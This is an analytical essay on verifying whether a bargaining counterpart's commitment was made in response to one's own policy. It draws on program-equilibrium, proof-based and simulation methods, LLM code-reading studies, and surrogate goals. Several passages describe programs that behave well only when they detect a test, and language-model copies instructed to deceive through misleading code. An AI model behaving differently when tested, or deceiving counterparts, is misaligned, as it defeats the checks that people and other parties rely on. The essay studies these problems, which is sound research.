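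You may also have to vary more than your own policy. A third chooser might ignore your policy and use a statistic instead, demanding 8 if more than 62.5% of people give way and 5 otherwise. Like the agent that bound itself because agents in general give way, it passes any test that varies only your policy. To detect this dependence, you have to lower the statistic to what it would be if everyone who reasons as you do refused, then run the chooser again.

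### Endless simulation

As it stands, the procedure above never finishes. The opportunist runs your policy to see how you would respond to a demand for 8, and your policy runs the inspection, which runs the opportunist on your policy again.

In a 2019 paper on robust program equilibrium, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy: each program stops simulating at random. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) defines his version for the Prisoner's Dilemma as a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other in a chain of simulations until one simulated copy cooperates without running its opponent. The copy above it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real programs.

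You can repair your policy in the same way by adding a first step that refuses any demand above 5 with probability 5%, without inspecting anything. When the opportunist runs your policy, the chain now ends at some copy that refuses at this step. The opportunist that ran this copy demands 5, not the 8 it demands of someone who always gives way, so the inspection one level up returns "responsive" and that copy of you refuses too. The same happens at every level above, so the real opportunist demands 5. If the first step randomly accepted demands instead, an opportunist would see acceptance at least one time in twenty and would sometimes demand 8.

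With this remedy, you refuse one independent commitment in twenty. On average, you lose 0.1 units each time you meet such a commitment, and the counterpart loses 0.4. The average chain runs through 19 further simulations. Lowering the probability to 1% cuts your average loss to 0.02 units but lengthens the average chain to 99.

With more than two parties, the number of simulations may grow without limit. For example, if every program simulates two others with probability 95%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw its depth in the chain, then give the programs it simulates random numbers that place them at a smaller depth.

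For the altered-policy test alone, you can leave out your actual policy and compare the demand you face with what the chooser would demand of the simple policies "always give way" and "never give way". These policies don't inspect anyone, so nothing loops. Random stopping is still necessary when a program has to find out what another will actually do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Proving instead of running

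A program can also reason about the other's code without running it. The best-known example cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound logical system proves only true statements.

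Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, even though each requires a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate, as long as the limit on proof length is high enough. Oesterheld's note shows that programs of this kind also cooperate with the ones that stop at random, so the two sides need not use the same method.

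For the conditional rule, one proof covers every policy you might have had, while a test covers only those on your list. For the old charter, the proof is trivial because the code returns 8 without reading its input.

Proofs work much less well when a demand depends on a search that failed. Suppose a chooser demands 8 unless it finds a short proof that you would refuse. To prove that it will demand 8 of you, you must prove that its search fails. Checking every possible proof up to the limit would settle this, but in practice there are far too many. Duclaux and colleagues show that there is no general shortcut, because a system that could prove that each failed search fails, using proofs no longer than that search's own limit, would contradict itself. Their example is a program that cooperates with everybody except one named opponent. Whether a DupocBot with the same limit can prove that this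 program will cooperate with it depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

In practice the inspector therefore needs more computing power than the program it inspects. Two parties that inspect each other can't both have more.

### What no checker can decide

No checker can correctly report, for every chooser, whether its demand depends on your policy by reading its code. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

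For any program Q, you can build a chooser that runs Q for as many steps as your policy has letters. If Q has finished by then and your policy refuses 8, the chooser demands 5. Otherwise it demands 8. This chooser always gives an answer. Since you can pad a policy to any length, the chooser's demand depends on your policy exactly when Q would eventually finish. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

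The theorem applies to checkers that must be right about every program, so it does not rule out checkers that sometimes give no verdict. There are two established ways to relax that requirement.

The first method is to compare texts. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain outside its creator's control, can be used to threaten others into adopting a particular contract without running into Rice's theorem, because it only has to check whether they adopted exactly that text. You could similarly keep a list of choosers that you have already examined and accept any exact copy of one. This is fragile in the same way as the identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even a harmless change to a chooser's text means it no longer matches the list.

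The second is to check what a program reads. Cooper and colleagues face a similar problem. They want to disregard any result that depends on another program's private random numbers, but they can't decide in general whether a result does, so they check whether the program accessed those numbers. Likewise, if you ran a chooser and it never opened the file on you, its demand can't depend on that file. This is the information test again, but its strictness does less harm with software, because an honest counterpart can take the file away from its chooser and lose nothing.

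### Programs that recognise a test

A counterpart may let you run its chooser without showing you the code. The chooser could then behave well only when you are testing it. For example, it might look up each policy's owner in a business register. Your altered policies have no registered owner, so it demands 8 from all of them, as an old charter would. When it meets a real business, it reads the record and demands 8 from soft businesses and 5 from firm ones.

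Duclaux and colleagues note that a program's behavior on test inputs reveals nothing about its behavior on other inputs, so testing deters opportunism only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real encounter. The chains of simulation described above meet this condition when everyone uses programs of the same kind. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, a simulated program can't tell how many levels lie above it, so it can't tell that it is being simulated. An inspector who writes altered policies by hand, however, has to make them look like real ones, including the registration number.

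*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* also contains a theorem on the value of partial information. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game without programs. Partial information about the counterpart's code therefore helps you only if different behaviour would have changed that information.

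In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight small programs, the same researchers gave each program a blurred picture of its opponent and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the picture removed. A program cooperated if the picture made it probable enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the picture removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the picture removed all the uncertainty. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but it seems likely that other programs would also need to see more of their opponents if they required more certainty.

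### Who wrote the program

Suppose you have the complete code, you know it is running, and it consists of a single instruction to demand 8. It passes every test above, but it would be the same whether the founders wrote it a century ago or somebody wrote it last week after studying you.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example of two readable programs getting into a commitment race in this way. Two people have their AI assistants schedule a meeting between them. The first person gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and both get 0 if the assistants don't agree. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that can't yield. The best reply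 to that is a program that can't yield, so the first submits "always slot 1", the second submits "always slot 2", and they don't meet. Neither program reads the other's code, but each owner chose his program because of how he expected the other's program to respond.

To find the dependence, you have to inspect whatever chose the program, and then whatever chose that. Suppose the history of a demand for 8 has three steps:

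| Step | If your file describes you as soft | If your file describes you as firm |
|---|---|---|
| In 2019, the directors buy software that installs bargaining programs | They buy it | They buy it |
| In March, the software reads your file and installs a program | It installs "demand 8" | It installs "demand 5" |
| In April, the installed program meets you | It demands 8 | It would have demanded 5 |

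The program you met in April demands 8 whichever file you show it, so testing only that program won't reveal any dependence on you. The directors' purchase didn't depend on you either. The dependence entered in March, and you would have found it by going back to the software, changing the file and rerunning everything that followed.

You can stop tracing back when you reach a step that finished before any information about you, or about people who reason as you do, could have influenced it. A certified date can show that a step was finished before information about you could have influenced it, but it can seldom rule out the influence of information about people who reason as you do. More often, you trace the code back to a person's decision. The directors may have bought the software because people usually give way to it, and no code records that. You then have to rely on minutes, messages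 and other evidence of people's reasons.

### Trained networks

Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe these numbers as incomprehensible to other agents, and say that feeding one network's numbers into another takes too much computation to be practical and has no clear meaning. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. The network has no line of code you can read that checks whether you accept 8, but you can still run it on altered files, so simulation is the more practical method.

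Their method avoids this by having a language model write each player's policy as ordinary code. The code is readable, but the way it is produced is a particularly clear example of the problem above. The language model reads the opponent's code and revises its own until it has the best reply it can find, so anything it commits to is a response to the opponent. If its best reply to you were the single instruction to demand 8, the code would not show that it was written in response to yours.

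For a neural network, the procedure that wrote the program is training. A network that practised bargaining against partners who usually gave way may have acquired a habit of demanding 8, and would then do so whatever your file contained. The altered-policy test for such a habit is to repeat the training with partners who refuse and see whether the habit still appears. This may be practical for a short final stage of training, but hardly for all of it.

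Records of training could narrow the search. During training, a developer could timestamp hashes of the training material, the scoring rules and intermediate copies of the network. An inspector could later repeat a few stretches of training and check that they lead from one copy to the next, allowing for small differences between machines. Such a record could show that the network finished training before anyone had heard of you, or that it had practised on imitations of you. It would not show why the developer chose those practice partners. It would also need to cover every network the developer trained, since the developer could train ten and keep the one that demands 8. Language models all learn from huge amounts of human writing that includes accounts of people backing down, so an inspector needs to know whether those accounts changed the demand, which a list of training material can't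 show.

Remote attestation lets you check that the program you inspected is the one running. The computer's processor signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and you compare this with the published code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses this technique to bind AI agents to agreements. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, whose running software both parties verify before they sign. The agent must supply a proof that each action respects the contract, and the Airlock carries out only actions with a valid proof.

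Ciliberto and colleagues stress that their system never looks inside the agent. In one of their examples, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7, which the hotel lacks. The Airlock doesn't detect the motive, and its guarantees don't depend on detecting it.

A system like this would make commitments much easier to prove and much harder to undo, but it would provide no evidence of why a party made them. On its own, it would help an opportunist as much as a counterpart with an old charter. It could provide that evidence if the counterpart also ran its chooser inside the sealed environment, where an agent can reach the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists. You could then verify that the chooser saw the counterpart's costs and needs but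 no file on you. This automated clean room would have the same weaknesses as an ordinary one, and a neural network used as the chooser would also bring in whatever it learned in training.

### Language models as readers

Until recently, programs were bad at analyzing one another's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis was so unreliable in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code that the best finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents.

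Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

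Suppose a model could recognise responsive choosers equally well. In the example with ten independent counterparts and thirty disguised ones, a model that is right 88% of the time accepts 8.8 of the ten and 3.6 of the thirty, so 71% of the commitments it accepts are independent. At 84% accuracy the figure is about 64%. Accepting is worthwhile if more than 60% are independent, which requires an accuracy of about 82%, so on these numbers reading the code would be just accurate enough. The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool the model. But o4-mini is a 2025 model, and its successors probably read code better.

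Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before each round, a copy could read its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some copies to deceive when it helped, including through how their code looked. Only these copies often used feints, meaning programs written mainly to mislead a reader. They didn't do much better than their opponents, which suggests that misleading a competent reader is hard, at least in simple games.

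The researchers in this experiment also traced how far each program used its opponent's code while running, which was highest in the first round and then dropped sharply. Yet another language model, acting as judge, found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of programs from the second round onwards. The players had stopped writing code that read the opponent's program and were reading it themselves before writing their own. A check on what the programs accessed would therefore have passed more and more of them as independent as the game went on, though nearly all were responses to the opponent. The judge could compare each program with the opponent's previous one, and it also had a description of the strategy behind the newer program, which the opponent never saw.

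In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players publish strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. The paper reports that the same reasoning that leads a player to defect when it can't read its opponent's strategy leads it to cooperate conditionally when it can. Prose is easier to publish than code, and a prose strategy could include the reason for a demand. But a reason that doesn't affect what the strategy does is worth no more than any other explanation from the counterpart.

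### Results that assume exact verification

Some of the most hopeful results about bargaining between programs assume that the parties can carry out the altered-policy test perfectly. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Each contains a default program, which bargains as its owner would have bargained anyway. Against another program, it goes through these steps:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiating one.
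2. If it isn't, play the default.
3. If it is, run the two defaults against each other to find out what would have happened.
4. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs would replace it with the same better one, play the better one. Otherwise, stick to the default.

In the scheduling example, the defaults never agree on a slot, so each person gets 0. The programs could choose slot 3 instead, which gives each person 1.

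Three of the paper's results rest on this construction. Proposition 1 shows that if both sides use it, neither ends up worse off than under the defaults. Proposition 2 shows that each side will want to use some such program if it is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Theorem 3 adds, under similar assumptions, that each side will want to accept renegotiation at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing, which is 1 each in the scheduling example. All three results assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly and can tell from the text whether a program has the required form. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

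Like the conditional rule, the third step requires knowing what the counterpart would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the assumption that such facts can be verified "verifiable logical counterfactuals". Without it, a party can't check that the counterpart satisfies participation independence.

The Center plans to study surrogate goals as a possible substitute. A party builds a successor that cares slightly more about a new goal than about the party's original one, so that others aim their threats at the new goal. If the party hands over all its bargaining to this successor, counterparts might only have to verify the change of goal, not how the successor would have behaved in other circumstances. The equivalent for the conditional rule would be to verify that the chooser never had access to information about you, instead of working out what it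 would have done with different information.

The results also assume that the parties commit simultaneously. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but wants to check whether it does when one party can influence another by committing first. It also wants to cover the possibility that AI systems could respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment, which is the case closest to the conditional rule.

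This is straightforward for a small program. The chooser that reads a statistic has one number for its belief about how many people give way and one line for its decision rule, so you can change the number and run it again. A neural network's beliefs are harder to locate. Duclaux and colleagues expect that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network compute, will help agents reason about each other's behaviour. An inspector who could find the part of a network that represents its forecast of your response could set it to "refuses" and check whether the network still demanded 8. This would be almost exactly the logical test that the formula states, but the inspector would also have to know that the network held no second copy of the forecast.

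## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Most people facing a committed counterpart have much less evidence than an inspector who can read and edit its code. You may have only a dated charter, some meeting minutes and a suspicion, but you still have to answer the demand for 8.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's policy of accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the counterpart gains nothing by making it requires no evidence. The highest probability of accepting is 5/6 for a demand of 6 units, 5/8 for 8 and 5/9 for 9.

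A lower probability of accepting would also deter the counterpart. For example, you could accept with a probability equal to the share you are offered, which is 20% when the counterpart offers you 2 units. The counterpart would still do best by asking for 5, but you would refuse far more deals than you need to.

If you accept 62.5% of the time against a truly independent counterpart, you earn about 1.25 units on average, 0.75 less than if you always gave way, and the counterpart averages 5 instead of 8. In the hundred encounters with ten independent counterparts, you earn about 462 units if the other ninety know your policy and split evenly, compared with 450 if you always refuse and 470 if you have perfect knowledge.

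### What a test adds

Suppose you also have a test of independence, which could be any of the checks on dates, records or code, or a combination of them. It passes 90% of independent commitments and 20% of disguised ones. If you give way only on a pass, you average 1.8 units against an independent counterpart. A disguiser gets 8 units one time in five, or 1.6 on average, which is far less than 5. You are therefore refusing more often than deterrence requires, and you can afford to give way to some commitments that fail. If you give way to a fraction y of them, a disguiser averages

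8 × (0.2 + 0.8y),

which stays below 5 as long as y is below about 53%. At that rate you give way to about 95% of independent commitments and average about 1.91 units, while a disguiser still gets just under 5.

Without a test, you have to spread your refusals evenly over everybody who demands 8. With one, you can direct them at the commitments that fail. Let a be the chance that a disguised commitment passes and b the chance that an independent one does. You need to refuse disguisers 3/8 of the time, so you refuse a fraction (3/8)/(1 − a) of all failures. The chance that you refuse an independent commitment is then

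(3/8) × (1 − b)/(1 − a).

Here independent commitments fail one-eighth as often as disguised ones, so you refuse independent ones 4.7% of the time instead of 37.5%. If a is above 5/8, refusing every commitment that fails isn't enough, and you also have to refuse some that pass. The table assumes that 90% of independent commitments pass.

| Chance that a disguised commitment passes | Your average against an independent counterpart |
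|---|---|
| 0% | 1.93 |
| 20% | 1.91 |
| 50% | 1.85 |
| 62.5% | 1.80 |
| 80% | 1.41 |
| 90% | 1.25 |

A test that half of all disguisers pass is nearly as good as one that none pass. Making a test easier for independent counterparts to pass can therefore matter more than making it harder for disguisers. If no disguisers passed but only half of the independent counterparts did, you would average 1.63, less than in the 50% row.

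The original test gains you about 0.66 units each time you meet an independent commitment (1.91 − 1.25). If checking lowers your payoff by more than that, you do better with the plain policy. The independent counterpart gains about four times as much, because its average rises from 5 units to about 7.6.

### The deterrence condition

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Let d be the demand, f what the counterpart would get without committing, and r what it gets if you refuse. Let P be the overall chance that you give way to its best disguise, counting both passes and failures. Disguise doesn't pay if

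P × d + (1 − P) × r < f, or P < (f − r)/(d − r).

In the running example, the ceiling is (5 − 0)/(8 − 0), or 5/8. This condition doesn't depend on the share of counterparts that use disguises. Each counterpart compares what it would get from disguise with what it would get from an even split, and as long as your policy stays fixed, the number of others in disguise affects neither amount.

Deterrence depends on how often the best available disguise passes your test. If the test catches nine in ten backdated charters but passes 70% of delegates who know nothing about you, disguisers will send delegates, and they will earn 5.6 units if you give way on every pass. Disguise is easier to deter when preparing it reduces the disguiser's payoff. A reduction of 1 unit raises the ceiling from 62.5% to 75%.

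A disguiser must also not get repeated attempts. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, which is above the ceiling even if you give way only when it passes.

The refusal also has to be final. If a refused counterpart can come back and ask for an even split, r is 5 and the ceiling falls to zero. If you still accepted a demand of 9 five times in nine, the counterpart could settle for 5 the rest of the time and average about 7.2. So you need to check that the counterpart really is bound before using any of these probabilities.

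### How likely a passing commitment is to be independent

Suppose that 10% of the commitments you face are independent and the rest are disguised. Out of a hundred, 9 of the 10 independent ones pass, and so do 18 of the 90 disguised ones. A passing commitment therefore has a 9 in 27 chance, or one third, of being independent. That is well below the 60% at which giving way beat refusing everyone in the earlier examples, so it may seem that you should refuse even commitments that pass.

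The 60% figure applied when the number of disguisers stayed the same however well your test worked. If counterparts know your policy and the test catches 80% of disguises, disguise earns them less than 5, so they give it up and nearly all the remaining commitments are independent. If 90% are still disguised, something is wrong. Perhaps counterparts don't know the policy, or have found a disguise that passes more often than you thought. The one-third figure is a good reason to look for the fault, and to be wary of trusting a counterpart with anything else, even after it passes. But it doesn't determine whether giving way to counterparts that pass makes disguise profitable.

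Courts also have to decide on incomplete evidence. In American civil cases, the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) shows how much this probability depends on the mix of cases that reach court. Suppose a piece of evidence turns up in 10% of cases where the defendant's act was harmful and 5% of cases where it was harmless. If a court sees 100 cases of each kind, the act was harmful in two-thirds of the cases with this evidence. If it sees 20 harmful and 100 harmless cases, the share is two-sevenths. Kaplow argues that the standard of proof should be set by weighing the harmful acts it deters against the harmless ones it discourages.

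Refusing any commitment that is probably disguised would also be unstable, for the same reason as blanket suspicion of rocks. Once disguise became rare, it would be advantageous again.

Once a steady policy works, nearly every commitment that fails your test comes from an honest counterpart with poor records, but you still have to refuse about 47% of those commitments. Kaplow similarly observes that most defendants in court may be innocent if the law deters most harmful acts and many harmless acts look like them.

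### Testing the assumptions

**The counterpart responds to incentives.** Refusal doesn't deter a counterpart that committed blindly, which is the kind the symmetry objection supposes. You average 1.25 units against it, compared with zero if you always refuse. You also can't deter a company that will go bankrupt unless it gets 8 units, since a 62.5% chance of survival is better for it than a certain 5 units that won't save it. The numbers in the condition have to measure what the counterpart cares about, which may not be proportional to the units.

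The 62.5% ceiling assumes that the counterpart would otherwise get an even split. If its alternative is worth only 4 units, the ceiling falls to 50%, and giving way 62.5% of the time would reward it for committing. With the test, you could then give way to at most 37.5% of the counterparts that fail. If you aren't sure what the counterpart would otherwise get, a low estimate is safer for deterrence, but you will refuse more independent counterparts.

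**You agree about what is fair.** In the earlier example, one party asked for 5 units under Nash's solution and the other for about 6.7 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If you are the first party, you accept the second party's demand 75% of the time, so a quarter of such deals fail although neither side is trying to exploit the other. Smaller disagreements waste less, since you would accept a demand for 5.5 about 91% of the time. Yudkowsky doesn't intend these refusals as punishment, and parties who both understand the policy need not resent them. But if you revise your idea of fairness whenever people turn you down, you give them a reason to do it more often.

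**The counterpart knows your policy.** It also has to know roughly how good your test is. If you give way to 53% of failures and it thinks its disguise has a 25% chance of passing when the real chance is 20%, it expects about 5.2 units from the disguise and tries it. You can guard against such mistakes by giving way only on a pass. That lowers your average against independent counterparts from 1.91 to 1.80, but disguise is then worth trying only if it passes more than 62.5% of the time. This seems worthwhile when a refusal leaves you no worse off than the deal would. It's also better to publish the test's error rates but keep its methods private, since a counterpart that knows the methods can design a better disguise.

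### When refusal costs more than the deal

So far, a refusal has left both sides with nothing, but it can also leave them worse off than if they had never met, as when two drivers crash or a counterpart carries out a threat. Suppose you lose K units from a refusal and the counterpart loses L. Then r is −L, and the ceiling becomes (5 + L)/(8 + L). The last two columns give your average against an independent counterpart.

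| Refusal costs you | Refusal costs the counterpart | Highest safe rate of giving way | Without a test | With the 90%/20% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 83.3% | 0 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 97.2% | −0.83 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 62.5% | −36.25 | −2.78 |

If refusal hurts the counterpart a lot, you can deter it with few refusals. When each side loses 100 units from a refusal, you need to refuse less than 3% of the time, although without a test you still lose more from those refusals than you gain from the concessions. If refusal hurts only you, you need to refuse as often as before and lose 100 units each time. The test becomes more valuable as your own loss from refusal rises, because it cuts your refusals of independent counterparts to one-eighth in every row.

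The share of independent counterparts does matter when you decide whether deterrence is worthwhile. You get 5 units from each counterpart you deter, while always giving way gets you 2 from every counterpart. In the last row, refusing without a test is better than always giving way only if fewer than about 7% of counterparts are independent. With the test, refusing is better up to about 39%.

### Who should have to prove it

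Kaplow (2012) points out in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* that lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean both how convinced the court must be and who loses if nobody presents any evidence. The deterrence condition deals with how strict you need to be, but you still have to decide how to treat a counterpart that shows you nothing.

Silence should count as a failed test, because otherwise every disguiser could pass by saying nothing. The counterpart usually holds the records, and an independent one gains four times as much from a good test as you do, so it has more reason to take on the burden of checking. When you hold the relevant record, such as proof of when you first announced your terms, you should be the one to produce it.

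Refusing everyone who fails the test is hard on honest parties without records, such as heirs who have a century-old charter but no minutes. But you can give way to some of those who fail. Suppose that only 20% of independent counterparts can prove their case and no disguiser can. If you refuse everyone else, you average 0.4 units against independent counterparts. If you give way to 62.5% of those who fail, you average 1.4, compared with 1.25 without a test, and counterparts still have no incentive to disguise their commitments.

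*Preponderance of Evidence* takes a more favourable view of the ordinary legal standard. It finds that in negligence cases where the evidence is imperfect and in the parties' hands, the more-likely-than-not standard, together with the usual rules on admissible evidence, gives people the strongest incentive to take care. Kaplow traces results of this kind to models in which people choose only whether to do something harmful, so there are no harmless acts for mistaken penalties to discourage. With commitments, mistaken refusals can also discourage innocent counterparts. A company that really needs 8 may take its business elsewhere if it expects you to question its motives and then refuse, and you would then lose the 2 units.

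### Making mistakes cheaper

You can also agree beforehand on changes that make a mistaken refusal less harmful, such as safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party better off however they bargain. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) first proposed these in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who have representatives negotiate for them and can change the representatives' instructions.

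One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that answers such threats, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed, so her incentives don't change. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. If each side would otherwise lose 100 units when the agent refuses, as in the third row of the table, your average without a test rises from −0.83 to 1.94.

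The agent has to give way as often as before, because otherwise Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in 101 scenarios. Because a model that knows a threat is harmless might refuse it more readily, one method used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method and further training on examples both matched the model's usual responses much better than a simple instruction did, and the three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. Alice still has to trust that the agent cares about the burned money, but she can check that without knowing why Bob gave it the goal.

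When both sides would suffer, they can replace the whole game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Your payoff is listed first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| You dare, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| You swerve, the other dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
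| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The other player can also concede, which gives you 8 and them 0. They would never normally do this, because swerving is always better for them. Under the agreement, each of you writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two papers determine what you both do. If only you write "dare", the other player concedes and you pay them 3, which leaves you with 5 and them with 3. If both of you write "dare", a lottery decides whether you crash, with probability 5/12, or swerve.

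Every replacement payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This leaves the strategic situation unchanged, so both players should choose as they would have before, and neither can end up worse off. The deterrence ceiling is also the same, at 12/14 in the original and 6/7 in the replacement. But mistakenly refusing an independent darer now lowers your payoff by 5 units instead of 10.

If you softened only the crash payoff, to −2, the ceiling would fall from 6/7 to 5/7. A counterpart facing your old rate of refusal would then average about 4 from daring, compared with 3 if both of you swerved, so it would dare more often. Participation independence, as the Center on Long-Term Risk defines it, is meant to guard against this.

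The replacement method doesn't work directly when players are simply dividing 10 units, because 8–2 and 5–5 splits both use all 10, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can usually overcome this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. The method also assumes that people play the replacement exactly as they would have played the original, which real bargainers might not do.

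Some safe Pareto improvements need very little verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use certain actions. You would not need to know why your counterpart committed to anything. But the parties have to allow for such an agreement when they make their commitments, because a counterpart that has already committed to 8 without exceptions may be unable to join.
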